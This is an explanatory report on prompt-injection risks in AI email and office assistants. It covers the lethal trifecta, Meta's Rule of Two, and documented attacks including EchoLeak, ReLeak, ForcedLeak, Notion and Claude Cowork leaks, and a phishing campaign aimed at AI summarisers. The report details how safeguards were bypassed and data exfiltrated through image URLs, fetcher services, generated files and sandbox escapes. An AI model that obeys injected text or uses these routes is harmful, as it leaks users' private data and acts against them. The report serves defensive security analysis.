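# AI assistants that need private data, untrusted content and outbound action at once

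## Which three capabilities are at issue, and why do these assistants need all of them?

An AI assistant for email, calendars or office work is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It reads a person's messages and files and uses software tools to do things such as search a mailbox, send a reply, move a meeting or look something up on the web. Engineers call such a program an agent when it takes several steps by itself toward a goal the user has set. Menlo Ventures' *LLM-Enhanced Messaging*, a venture-capital firm's map of the market, covers products ranging from tools that label incoming mail and draft replies to platforms that combine the inbox with customer records, the calendar and project-management software.

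An email assistant can see private data, reads text that strangers wrote, and can send things out or change them. This combination creates a security problem. Two design rules from 2025 forbid or restrict the combination, yet much of the assistant's ordinary work requires all three capabilities. Both rules are based on a weakness in how language models take in text.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email that the assistant has just fetched as a single sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text, and it continues that sequence. Developers insert markers to show where each part begins, and they train models to give the user's part more weight. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and the training only makes the right behaviour more likely.

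In a prompt injection attack, an attacker writes instructions into text that the assistant will later read, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate input for each.

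The attacker needs only the victim's email address, not access to the account. In Willison's example from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the attacker sends him an email falsely telling his assistant that Willison wants his password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from his inbox. Forwarding them could give the attacker access to his other accounts, and deleting them would hide the theft.

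Models often ignore such messages, but nobody can predict when they will. Output varies from run to run, a warning in the developer's instructions reduces the chance that a model obeys but doesn't eliminate it, and an attacker can phrase the same order in countless ways. Meta's post *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models). *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (May 2026), a survey of research on agent security, similarly concludes that better-worded instructions to the model cannot fully resolve the problem.

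### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

If a model may follow a stranger's instructions, the damage depends on what else the system can reach. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send that data out. Untrusted content is any text or image reaching the model that an attacker could control. He advises people who connect their own tools to an assistant to avoid the combination altogether.

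External communication covers more than sending mail. If an assistant's answers can include pictures, an injected instruction can make the model write an image address that points to the attacker's server and ends with the contents of a private email. When the user's app loads the picture, the request sends that text to the attacker. An ordinary web request can leak data the same way, and so can a link if the user clicks it.

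The trifecta is a property of the whole system, so a developer cannot find it by inspecting one tool. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) describes a test in which an agent called Hermes, running on the language model GLM-5.1, had one add-on that reads an Outlook inbox and another that sends email to any address. The test inbox held a message from a chief financial officer with contract amounts for an audit, and a phishing email, supposedly from a business partner, that asked for the audit correspondence. The agent sent the correspondence, although neither add-on was malicious. A real stranger might not know which add-ons the user had installed, but the attacker in this test did, and named the sending one in the email.

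Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session, meaning one run with one working memory, until research produces a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent has property A if it can process untrustworthy inputs, B if it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and C if it can "change state or communicate externally". Meta says the rule drew on Willison's trifecta and on a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser.

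Meta's third property is wider than Willison's because it includes the ability to "change state", which means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file, accepting an invitation or paying a bill. An assistant that reads incoming mail and can delete messages, but can't send anything out, lacks Willison's third capability because no data can leave. It still has all three of Meta's properties, and a hostile email could make it empty the mailbox. Willison was describing theft, while Meta also wanted to cover sabotage and unauthorised action. "Outbound action" is a convenient term for both halves of C.

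Others have widened the trifecta in the same direction. *ASTELD* (2026) relays Microsoft's security analysis of OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on the user's own computer. In that analysis, the third condition is the ability to act on external services as well as communicate with them. The possible consequences it lists include new software on the machine, altered system settings, and changes to the files in which OpenClaw keeps its memory, which let the attack survive a restart. Those memory changes matter for the Rule of Two because a new session is clean only if nothing the attacker wrote carries over into it.

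Meta's rule makes an exception for requests that need all three properties when the agent cannot start afresh partway through. In that case, Meta says, the agent should not operate autonomously and needs at least supervision, meaning a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta mostly leaves open what counts as reliable, though it mentions research on oversight agents, which are models that check what other models do. The rule also allows an agent to change its configuration partway through a task. An agent could begin on the open web with no private data and gain access to internal systems only after its means of communication have been permanently disabled. Meta concedes that the rule fits some sought-after uses poorly, such as background processes in which stopping for a person is disruptive or ineffective.

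### Email-Bot

Meta explains the rule with a hypothetical personal assistant called Email-Bot. It summarises unread mail from various senders, reads the existing inbox to track updates and reminders, and sends replies or follow-ups for its user. In the attack scenario, a spam email contains an instruction to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker, and the bot does so with its ordinary tool for sending new mail.

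Email is an awkward case because reading it uses two of the three properties at once. A mailbox is private, and anyone can write to it. When Email-Bot opens an unread message, it has both private data and untrusted content, so the Rule of Two doesn't allow it to send anything as well.

Meta offers three solutions. Email-Bot could process mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so that the hostile message never reaches the model. It could work without any sensitive data, as in Meta's example of a test environment, though hardly anyone would want that for their own mail. Or it could send new messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Each option limits what the assistant can do for the user. The last still leaves it able to send messages, but Meta treats the restriction on C as met once that ability is narrow enough. This is a looser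 test than Willison's advice to avoid the combination.

### Five ordinary tasks

Email-Bot's duties are typical of what people ask of these products. Broken into steps, five common tasks draw on the three capabilities like this:

| Task | Step | Untrusted content | Private data | Outbound action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a customer | Read the customer's message | yes | | |
| | Look up the order and earlier correspondence | | yes | |
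| | Send the reply | | | yes |
| Move a meeting after an invitation | Read the invitation | yes | | |
| | Check the user's and colleagues' calendars | | yes | |
| | Move the old event, notify attendees | | | yes |
| Prepare a briefing from mail and the web | Read the relevant mail | yes | yes | |
| | Search the web and open pages | yes | | yes, through the requests |
| | Show the briefing on screen | | yes | |
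| Pay an invoice | Read the invoice | yes | | |
| | Compare it with the purchase order and supplier record | | yes | |
| | Order the payment | | yes, a sensitive system | yes |
| Sort the inbox | Read each new message | yes | yes | |
| | Compare it with the user's contacts and habits | | yes | |
| | Label, archive or delete it | | | yes, by changing state |

In the customer's case, the reply goes to the person who wrote the untrusted text. A list of trusted recipients, one of Meta's remedies for Email-Bot, offers little protection here because the customer is both the legitimate recipient and the possible attacker. A dishonest customer who gets the model to include someone else's order details will receive them in the normal reply.

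Moving a meeting often sends a message too, because calendar software commonly notifies everyone on the event. *SafeClaw-R* (2026), a study of safety controls for personal assistants, includes among its risky actions a calendar event whose external invitations leaked participants' email addresses. Moving a meeting also commits the user's time. The test suites in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) treat unapproved commitments as a separate kind of failure, such as agreeing that the user will attend a meeting or accepting a charge above the price the user approved. The suites pair every trap with a nearly identical case in which the assistant should act, so an assistant that always holds back also fails. This is a fair test, because users who ask for a meeting to be moved expect the assistant to move it.

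The briefing is the least obvious case of outbound action, since the user asked only for something to read. But to search the web, the assistant must send out queries and page addresses, and after it has read the mail, those can contain anything from the mail. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant deals with this by visiting only addresses that trusted sources returned, never ones it built itself. Doing the web research first and then opening the mailbox with communication off would also satisfy the rule, but this works only when the assistant can know what to look up before reading the mail.

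In the invoice example, an attacker can steal money by getting a false bank account into the payment, without any private data leaving, so a developer who guards only against leaks would miss the main danger. The two rules differ most clearly on inbox sorting. An assistant that can only label and archive mail never completes Willison's trifecta, provided it has no other way to send data out. But it has all three of Meta's properties, and an injected email could make it archive a bank's fraud warning unread. Much depends on which settings the sorting tool can change. *SafeClaw-R* gives its highest severity rating to a rule that automatically forwards all incoming mail. Many mail programs keep such a rule among the same filters that do the sorting, and once set up, it keeps copying mail without the assistant.

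### Features that need only two

Some useful features need only two of the three capabilities. The clearest example is a plain-text summary of the inbox, shown on the user's own screen with no images loaded and no live links. The assistant reads strangers' mail and private mail together, but it cannot send anything out. An injected instruction can still falsify the summary, which Meta counts among the lower-consequence outcomes of prompt injection. Allowing the summary to load images restores the third capability, outbound action, though the user would see hardly any difference.

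Answering questions about one's own archive works the same way, as does suggesting labels for the user to apply. Drafting a reply needs only two capabilities if the text stays on the screen, but saving it in the mail account changes state, and *SafeClaw-R* lists a draft containing sensitive internal data as a medium risk. Other features omit a different capability. A research assistant can browse freely if it has no access to the mailbox, and an assistant can safely send weekly figures to a team if it reads only documents that trusted colleagues wrote.

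An assistant needs all three capabilities when it finishes a task itself, such as answering a stranger, accepting an invitation or paying a supplier.

### How many people grant this access

People do connect these assistants to their accounts, though estimates of how many depend heavily on the source. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites frequently quoted figures from Menlo's 2026 report on consumer AI, in which 36% of consumers have given agents access to their email and 27% to their calendars. Browsers, messaging apps and cloud storage fall between those two figures, while health apps (23%) and financial accounts (20%) are lower. TechRadar does not say whether the percentages are of all consumers or only of those who use agents, a far smaller group. Menlo also has an interest in the answer. Its companion report on business spending, Menlo Ventures'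 *2026* (2026), carries a banner congratulating Anthropic, the maker of the Claude assistant, on its stock-market listing, which Menlo signs as Anthropic's partner.

Epoch AI and Ipsos polled 2,021 American adults in early March 2026. The respondents came from a panel recruited by random selection of addresses, and the pollsters weighted the answers to census benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes. Among people who had used an AI service in the past week, Ipsos (2026) found that 27% had at some point used AI inside another app, such as Copilot in Word or Gemini in Gmail, and 9% had used a system that completed tasks autonomously. Past-week users made up about half of the sample, so these figures come to roughly one adult in seven and one in twenty. They are only a loose measure of how many people give an assistant the access at issue, because Copilot in Word may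 never see a mailbox and Gemini in Gmail may summarise without sending.

Surveys by companies with something to sell vary more widely. SEON, a fraud-prevention firm, found in October 2026 that 68% of American adults used an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task (The Paypers, *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*). A month earlier, the public-relations agency Channel V Media had found that 8% of adults used agentic AI (Rijo, 2026, *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*). Habits could not have changed that much in a month, so respondents probably understood "agent" differently. The consultancy EY (2026) found that 16% of people across 23 markets had used AI that acts without human intervention, but its examples of autonomous AI include self-driving taxis.

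The surveys are more consistent on willingness to give agents access, and they show that many people hold back. In SEON's survey, 34% would share calendar access with an agent and 32% would share nothing. Biometric Update's *Consumer trust in autonomous agents sinks following security incidents* reports that the identity-software company Ping Identity found consumers particularly cautious about giving AI access to their money and email. Yet when Meta released a personal agent, Muse, it quickly became the most downloaded product in Apple's App Store, according to CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*. In *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a cybersecurity reporter at the news site Axios who had been wary of giving agents her files and browser described how she now has them triage her email and file her expenses.

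Employers often make the choice for office workers. In the Epoch and Ipsos poll, 10% of all adults had a paid Microsoft Copilot subscription through an employer or school, and 5% paid for one themselves.

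## How have hostile messages turned these assistants against their users?

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, including Outlook, Word and Teams. Since 2025 researchers have shown at least three times how an outsider could get an employee's private data out of it, and in two of those cases the attacker only had to send an email. The same research team found the two email attacks, EchoLeak and ReLeak, about eighteen months apart, so comparing them gives some idea of how much Microsoft's repairs achieved in between.

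### EchoLeak

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it first searches the company data that the employee can access: the mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history. It then gives the question and the passages it finds to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Only employees can use Copilot, but an outsider can add text to the data it searches by emailing an employee.

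In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, found that such an email could make Copilot pass data to the attacker. Aim told Microsoft and withheld the details until Microsoft had fixed the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), published that June. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. The attack works only when the victim asks Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email.

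*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes four safeguards that the attack had to get past. One was a set of classifiers, models that Microsoft uses to catch injected instructions before they reach Copilot's language model. The researchers addressed their email to the employee and didn't mention an AI. Ordinary work email is also full of instructions to its reader, so a classifier has little to distinguish the attack by. Ravia, who heads the lab, thinks detection is hard but not hopeless, and that it is hard partly because good training examples are scarce.

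Copilot's search then had to find the email, so the researchers wrote it to match questions on many everyday workplace topics. Once Copilot had retrieved it, the model followed the email's instructions, picked out the most sensitive information in its context and wrote that into a web address.

Getting the address to the attacker's server took the most work. Copilot deletes outside links from its answers, but the filter missed some valid ways of writing them. The first working version still needed the user to click. An image needed no click, because browsers load images automatically, but it had to pass a third safeguard. This was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images on a given page. Microsoft's list consisted largely of its own services. One of these, belonging to Teams, would fetch any web address on request, so the browser contacted Teams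 and Teams contacted the attacker's server. A SharePoint service (SharePoint hosts companies' internal websites) did the same, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

The last safeguard was that Copilot cites the documents it has used. The researchers got it to leave out their email, so an employee who checked the sources under the answer would not have found the email there.

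Ravia traces the attack to what he calls an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the company directed the model to private material inside it without the user's consent. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that acts through a program with many. He thinks security software should watch for such violations because hostile wording is so hard to recognise. Aim had developed a product of this kind, so it had an interest in the diagnosis. The flaw was nonetheless severe, rated 9.3 out of 10 on a standard scale, according to The Next Web. Ravia also says that no setting available to a company's administrators could have prevented the attack, and that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

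### ReLeak

Cato Networks, a network-security company, bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the lab became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the lab published a sequel, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which described three more zero-click ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the team had used AI agents to write and test hostile prompts, so part of the search for such flaws is now automated.

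The early stages resemble EchoLeak. An outsider emails an employee, who may never open the message. When the employee later asks Copilot for something ordinary, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material. It then follows the instructions in the email, looks up confidential information that the employee has permission to see, and sends that information out. Microsoft's classifiers failed to stop this, as they had in 2025. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot did not obey blunt orders but accepted instructions that looked like legitimate requests.

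The data could leave in any of three ways. In one, Copilot put the confidential text into the address of an image in its answer. The browser loaded the image automatically, which made Bing, Microsoft's search engine, fetch the address and deliver the text to the attacker's server. Microsoft patched this flaw on 15 November 2026.

The researchers also got data out through files. They made Copilot create a document with a link containing the data and save it in the company's online storage. Microsoft's background software then followed the link, even if the chat had already ended. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The patch came on 11 November.

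The remaining way to get data out was through Copilot's code sandbox, an isolated environment where the assistant runs short programs it has written. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic, but the researchers found ways round the block, and a program in the sandbox sent the data straight to an outside server. Microsoft patched this flaw first, on 17 September, and rated its severity at 8.6. When the report appeared, only this flaw had a full public record in the catalogue of known vulnerabilities; the other two had only reserved numbers.

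Each of the three exits worked on its own, so closing one would have left an attacker the other two. The researchers did not show all three working in a single attack. Cato said it was not aware of any affected customers.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and the Bing route stayed open for at least twelve weeks after Microsoft learned of it, though Infosecurity Magazine calls Microsoft's reaction prompt. The researchers concluded that "too little progress" had followed EchoLeak. They have a reason to say so, since their company sells protection for AI agents, but the history of the Bing route gives them some support.

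SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* summarises SearchLeak, an attack on the enterprise version of Copilot that the security firm Varonis published in June 2026. The attack needed the victim to click a prepared link rather than receive a hostile email. The link made Copilot search the victim's own data, and the results left through Bing's image-search function. Microsoft fixed that chain, and within about two months Cato reported another one that ended in a request from Bing. The list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025 included Bing's domains and the Teams domain that EchoLeak used.

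Cato's researchers conclude that a hostile email can still steer Copilot and that every new ability adds another possible way for data to leak. For example, two of ReLeak's three methods of extracting data relied on file generation and code execution, which EchoLeak had not used.

### Other ways in and out

Researchers have found similar routes in other companies' products. Notion, which makes software for businesses to keep their notes and databases, added AI agents in version 3.0, released in September 2025. Within a day, Abi Raghuram had reported an attack on them, which Willison describes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. The hostile text was in a PDF, in white letters on a white background. When a user asked the agent to summarise the document, the agent collected the names and revenue figures of the company's clients and leaked them through Notion's web search tool, which most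 people would think of as a way of reading. The tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so the agent could put the client list in an address on the attacker's server and "search" for it. Willison suggested making the tool refuse addresses as a stopgap.

A week later Willison wrote about ForcedLeak, an attack that Sasi Levi and Noma Security had reported against Agentforce, the AI agent product of the sales-software company Salesforce. An attacker could type hostile instructions into a public contact form on a company's website, and the form would save them in a sales record. The instructions took effect when an employee asked the AI about that record. As in EchoLeak, the data was sent out in an image address. Salesforce allowed images to load only from a list of domains, but one of those domains had expired. The researchers registered it, and the leaked customer data appeared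 in their server's logs. Salesforce corrected the list and later blocked the agent from producing links to untrusted domains.

Willison (2026) reported in May that Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft agent, could send email to the user's own inbox without asking for approval. These emails could contain images from outside servers, and when the user opened an email, the request for the image carried data to the attacker. Microsoft's file storage can also create download links that work without a login, so an injected instruction could leak such a link and let the attacker fetch the whole file.

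Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, limits outgoing traffic by default to a list of approved domains. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor pointed out that the list included Anthropic's service for developers, where any customer can upload files. Hostile text gave the agent the key to an account the attacker controlled, and the agent uploaded the user's files there. Anthropic has since closed a gap in a separate rule on which web pages the Claude chatbot may open.

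Salt Labs, a security research group, showed that a stranger's email could run code inside the environment of Manus, a general-purpose agent that can connect to Gmail. The group first sent Manus an email with a hidden instruction. Manus warned the user that the instruction was malicious, but the researchers concluded that it had begun to carry out the instruction and had stopped only when a security check interrupted it. They then disguised a simple test command in an unusual encoding. Manus tried to decode the text and, in doing so, ran it as a program on its server, warning the user only afterwards, TechRadar reports. Salt Labs ran only a basic statement, and any theft would have been a further step. Manus's developers have since fixed the flaw.

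An email attack on ChatGPT's deep research mode, in which the assistant works through many sources and writes a report, worked 50% of the time in testing. Outside researchers reported the attack to OpenAI in 2025, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of the email. It reads like a colleague's follow-up on a reorganisation and lists several believable tasks. One is to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system, which the email says the reader's assistant has permission to do.

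That figure comes from one email and one request. The test user had told ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails and check every source that might bear on the user's process for new employees. The hostile email was about a reorganisation but mentioned employee profiles and HR, so it could pass for one of those sources. A vaguer request might have produced a lower rate, and OpenAI does not give the number of attempts. Still, an attacker can write to everyone in a department and needs only one success. OpenAI also says that filters between an agent and the outside world usually miss attacks this developed, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

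### Exits that nobody had counted

In most of these cases the data left through a feature that few people would have listed among the assistant's means of sending anything.

| Exit | Case | Why it was easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| A Teams service that fetches web addresses | EchoLeak | It was Microsoft's own service, on the approved list |
| Bing fetching an image address | SearchLeak, ReLeak | It was also Microsoft's own |
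| Links inside generated files | ReLeak | Background software followed them, out of the user's sight |
| The code sandbox | ReLeak | The documentation described it as closed to outgoing traffic |
| Mail to the user's own inbox | Copilot Cowork | The recipient was the user |
| The web search tool | Notion 3.0 | Searching looks like reading |
| An expired domain | ForcedLeak | It was still on the list of trusted sites |
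| The vendor's upload service | Claude Cowork | It was Anthropic's own, though any customer could receive files there |

Applying the lethal trifecta or the Rule of Two to a product depends on a correct count of what the system can do. The Copilot that EchoLeak attacked was answering an employee's question on the employee's screen. A designer going down Meta's list could reasonably have decided that it read private data and strangers' mail but could not communicate externally, and that last answer would have been wrong.

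Several of the routes used to send data out also show the limits of approving destinations by domain name. An approved list controls which server gets the first request from the assistant or the browser, but not what that server does next. Some approved servers were designed to fetch content from other servers, while others changed owners or accepted uploads from anyone with an account.

Meta counts capabilities within a session, but data can leak after the session ends. A file that Copilot has saved can leak its contents later, and a message in the user's inbox leaks data when the user opens it, perhaps the next morning. Switching off communication during the session would not have prevented either leak unless the developer had also counted saving a file and writing to the user's own mailbox as outbound actions. Both count under Meta's wider definition, but a developer could miss them under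 a narrow reading of Willison's.

The published cases are a biased sample, though. Vendors tend to guard the obvious routes by which data can leave, such as email to strangers, and researchers get more attention for finding an unusual route than a well-known one. The table therefore probably overstates how many of these products' weaknesses involve overlooked routes, but it may fairly represent the weaknesses that remain once a vendor has dealt with the obvious ones. Even some published attacks used a known route. In the attack on ChatGPT's research mode, the data would have left through the assistant's ordinary web access.

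### What is known of real attacks

All the cases so far are demonstrations by researchers, who usually told the vendor before the public. Demonstrations have been frequent. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. There is much less evidence of criminals using the same methods. In September 2025 Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet had millions of dollars stolen in this way, and neither Microsoft nor Cato has reported a victim of EchoLeak or ReLeak.

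Cato generally can't see into the accounts of Microsoft's customers, so its statement about ReLeak shows little more than that nobody had come forward. Few victims would have had any reason to, because the victim of such an attack sees an ordinary answer to an ordinary question. In EchoLeak, the answer didn't even cite the hostile email. Microsoft's assurance about EchoLeak is stronger evidence, since Microsoft runs the servers.

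OpenAI says that most of the attacks it sees developed against ChatGPT try to make the assistant take a secret from the conversation and pass it to someone else, and that most of those it knows of fail because the model refuses. It doesn't say how many came from criminals and how many from researchers.

The clearest sign of hostile use came from Barracuda, an email-security company, which published an analysis of a phishing campaign on 7 October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the sample email looked like ordinary internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge mail by the sender's reputation. Its attachment was password-protected, with the password in the message, so that security software could not easily look inside. Opening the attachment would have led to stolen login details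 or malicious software. The email also contained hidden text meant to make the recipient's AI assistant present it as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The published account doesn't establish that the hidden text ever worked on anyone's assistant, but it does show that someone outside a research lab thought the text worth adding. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the summarising AI to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority, so that an employee would send the money to the attacker.

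Unlike the researchers' attacks, these messages don't need the assistant to send anything out, because the person reading the summary does the damage by opening the attachment or paying the wrong account. Even an assistant that only shows summaries on the user's own screen could help such an attack succeed. Meta considers a falsified summary a lesser harm. That looks doubtful for a company whose accounts department works from summaries, although the employee at least has a chance to notice something wrong before paying.

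One of Meta's remedies for Email-Bot was to let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders. A filter that relied on the visible sender address would have let the sample message through, because that address was the recipient's own.

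## What is lost without strangers' content or without private data?

Meta's first remedy for Email-Bot is to have it read only mail from trusted senders. This removes untrusted content (A) but keeps the private inbox (B) and the ability to send (C), and Meta calls it the [BC] version. If the filter works, the bot can answer mail without a person checking each reply. How much the user loses depends on who writes to them.

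### An invented inbox

The invented inbox below holds one day's mail for a sales manager who works at a small office furniture maker and is hiring someone for her team. Her approved senders are her colleagues, existing customers and suppliers, and the company's own software, such as its calendar and website.

| Messages (invented) | Number | Sender approved? | Containing text by someone not on the list |
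|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | 18 | yes | 7 |
| Existing customers and suppliers | 8 | yes | 2 |
| The company's own software | 4 | yes | 1 |
| New customers | 5 | no | |
| Job applicants | 4 | no | |
| Invitations from outside | 3 | no | |
| Known contacts using a new address | 2 | no | |
| Newsletters and advertising | 4 | no | |
| Phishing | 2 | no | |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 10 |

Email-Bot would skip 20 of the 50 messages and leave them for her to handle. She loses nothing when it skips the newsletters, and the filter is meant to keep out the phishing. But the other 14 need an answer, including the five enquiries from new customers, which a sales manager probably most wants answered quickly. A recruiter or a press officer would lose nearly all the benefit of the assistant, while an engineer who hears only from colleagues would lose little. The filter suits an assistant with a short, stable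 list of correspondents, such as one that collects delivery notices from three carriers.

Ten of the 30 approved messages may also be unsafe, because they contain text from outsiders. Two colleagues forwarded a complaint from a customer who isn't on the list, three replied to outsiders and left the outsiders' messages quoted underneath, and two attached documents that outsiders wrote, a quotation and a CV. Two customers forwarded mail from people she has never dealt with. The company's website sent her a notice containing what a visitor had typed into the contact form. The ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's agent also began with text typed into a web form. If any of these ten messages contains an injection, Email-Bot will read it while able to see the mailbox and send mail. The remaining messages from customers and suppliers are safe only if she is right to trust those people and their computers.

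The filter also has to cover old mail, because Email-Bot searches the existing inbox for context and many of the messages there are from strangers. EchoLeak worked through this kind of search.

### Filtering by author

Meta describes a stricter filter for a different example, an agent that writes and runs code on a company's internal systems with little supervision. The agent's developers would use "author-lineage" to filter every source that enters the model's working memory. Meta doesn't elaborate, but the term suggests tracing each piece of content back to the people who wrote it, regardless of who delivered it.

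In the invented inbox, such a filter would also block the ten approved messages that contain outside text, so Email-Bot would read only 20 of the 50 messages. The ten include the forwarded complaints, which colleagues presumably wanted someone to act on. Software could remove the forwarded text and keep the colleague's note, but Email-Bot would then read "Can you deal with this?" without the complaint.

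The approach fits code better than email. Programmers usually keep code in a version-control system, which records who changed each line. Email has no comparable record, so a colleague who pastes a customer's paragraph into a new message appears to have written it. The filter can also block harmless material, such as a price list that a supplier wrote years ago and the company has since adopted as its own.

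Meta proposes having a person review blocked sources, mark the false positives and give the agent access to them. This may be manageable for a code base, because the agent rereads the same files and one decision can last. Mail is new every day, so the sales manager would have to look through up to 30 blocked messages, which is most of the reading she wanted Email-Bot to do for her. She might also approve something dangerous, because the model reads white text on a white background that a person can't see.

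### Why the sender's address is weak evidence

A list of approved senders works only if the software knows who sent a message. The sender's software fills in the "From" line and can put any address there, so mail providers rely on three checks. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes which servers may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can verify. With DMARC, the receiving server checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line, and the domain's owner specifies what should happen to mail that fails. In *Prompt injection*, a security guide for a personal assistant, the assistant runs these checks before it acts on any email.

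SPF, DKIM and DMARC stop a stranger who types a colleague's address as the sender, the trick that Barracuda's internal-looking phishing sample appears to have relied on. But they authenticate only the domain, so an attacker who has stolen a colleague's password can send mail that passes all three. Mail from anyone with an account at a large webmail provider passes too, so a list of approved senders must name full addresses there instead of the provider's domain.

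Meta gives friends as its example of trustworthy senders, but it also warns that a hijacked Email-Bot might send phishing messages to the user's friends. If two friends both use Email-Bot and approve each other as senders, a message from one friend's hijacked bot reaches the other's bot with a genuine address and a valid signature. The attacker then needs to get past the filter only once, at whichever friend has the looser list.

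OpenAI's advice to companies is more pessimistic. One of the five principles in its *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) is to assume that context is untrusted, because retrieved documents and tool responses can shape an agent's behaviour as directly as the user's instructions do. If a company applies that principle to its own internal mail, hardly any email assistant qualifies as [BC], whichever senders it accepts mail from. OpenAI also warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people toward less governed alternatives. A sales manager whose assistant ignores new customers may well paste their enquiries into a chatbot that her employer doesn't know about.

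### Without private data

Email-Bot can't do its job without a mailbox, but other assistants can work with untrusted content and outbound action but no private data, which Meta calls an [AC] version. Meta's example is a research assistant that operates a web browser, visits any address and fills in forms. It runs in a restrictive sandbox, an isolated environment, without the stored session data that would keep the browser signed in to the user's accounts. A hostile page may still take control of the model, but there is no mail to steal or account to misuse.

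An assistant without access to private data still gets a little from the user's request. A person who wants quotes from three plumbers has to supply a name and a phone number, and a hostile page could get the assistant to submit them somewhere else. Meta limits the assistant's private information to this first request and would tell the user how the data might be shared.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that Meta's diagram labelled any two of the properties together as "safe", although untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher there, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but not with systems that matter to the user's security, for example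 because it is isolated from the company's live systems. Under that definition, logging out is not enough to remove B if the browser can still reach a company's unprotected internal pages.

OpenAI's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer and carries out web tasks for ChatGPT, gives a good idea of what an assistant can still do without access to private accounts, because OpenAI launched it without logins and added them soon afterwards. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users that it worked only on public pages and could not sign in or pay. It could check whether a restaurant had a table, find flights, compare stock in nearby shops and ask businesses for quotes through their public forms. On 25 August OpenAI added a sign-in form, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. OpenAI now also suggests using the browser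 to sign in to a utility account and compare plans, and to reconcile invoices and update records in accounting software.

All the tasks that needed no login were about the outside world. An assistant without private data can find a restaurant with a free table for six, but it can't choose an evening when all six are free or allow for a vegetarian in the group unless the user types in those details. It can't answer a customer, sort an inbox or check an invoice against a purchase order and pay it. Of the five office tasks in the first section's table, it can do only the web half of the briefing.

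### Logged-out modes today

OpenAI used to offer this restriction as a named choice. Its Atlas web browser had a "logged out mode" in which the agent used none of the browser's existing cookies. *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explained that in this mode the agent was not logged in to any account without the user's specific approval. When Atlas launched in October 2025, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, recommended the mode for any task that required no action within the user's accounts. He thought the logged-in mode suited narrow tasks on very trusted sites, and his example of a riskier request was "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed", which is close to what Email-Bot does. Willison, who reproduced Stuckey's statement, called the logged-out mode very smart but thought the logged-in mode left ordinary users with security decisions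 they should not have to make. Zenity Labs, a security research group, made a similar complaint and added that an agent signed in to mail, calendar and social media takes in more text from strangers and can do more damage once hijacked.

Atlas was scheduled to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. OpenAI moved the agent's browsing into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* and Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* show that both companies now give their assistants a separate browser, as well as an extension that works in the user's own browser.

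| Browser | Signed in at the start? | After the user signs in to a site |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | no | ChatGPT can use the login for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it |
| Built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app | no | The user can clear logins in the settings |
| Codex extension for Chrome | yes, to the user's existing accounts | |
| Claude Cowork's built-in browser | no, unless the user imports logins | Claude can use the login in later sessions on that computer |
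| Claude in Chrome | yes, to the user's existing accounts | |

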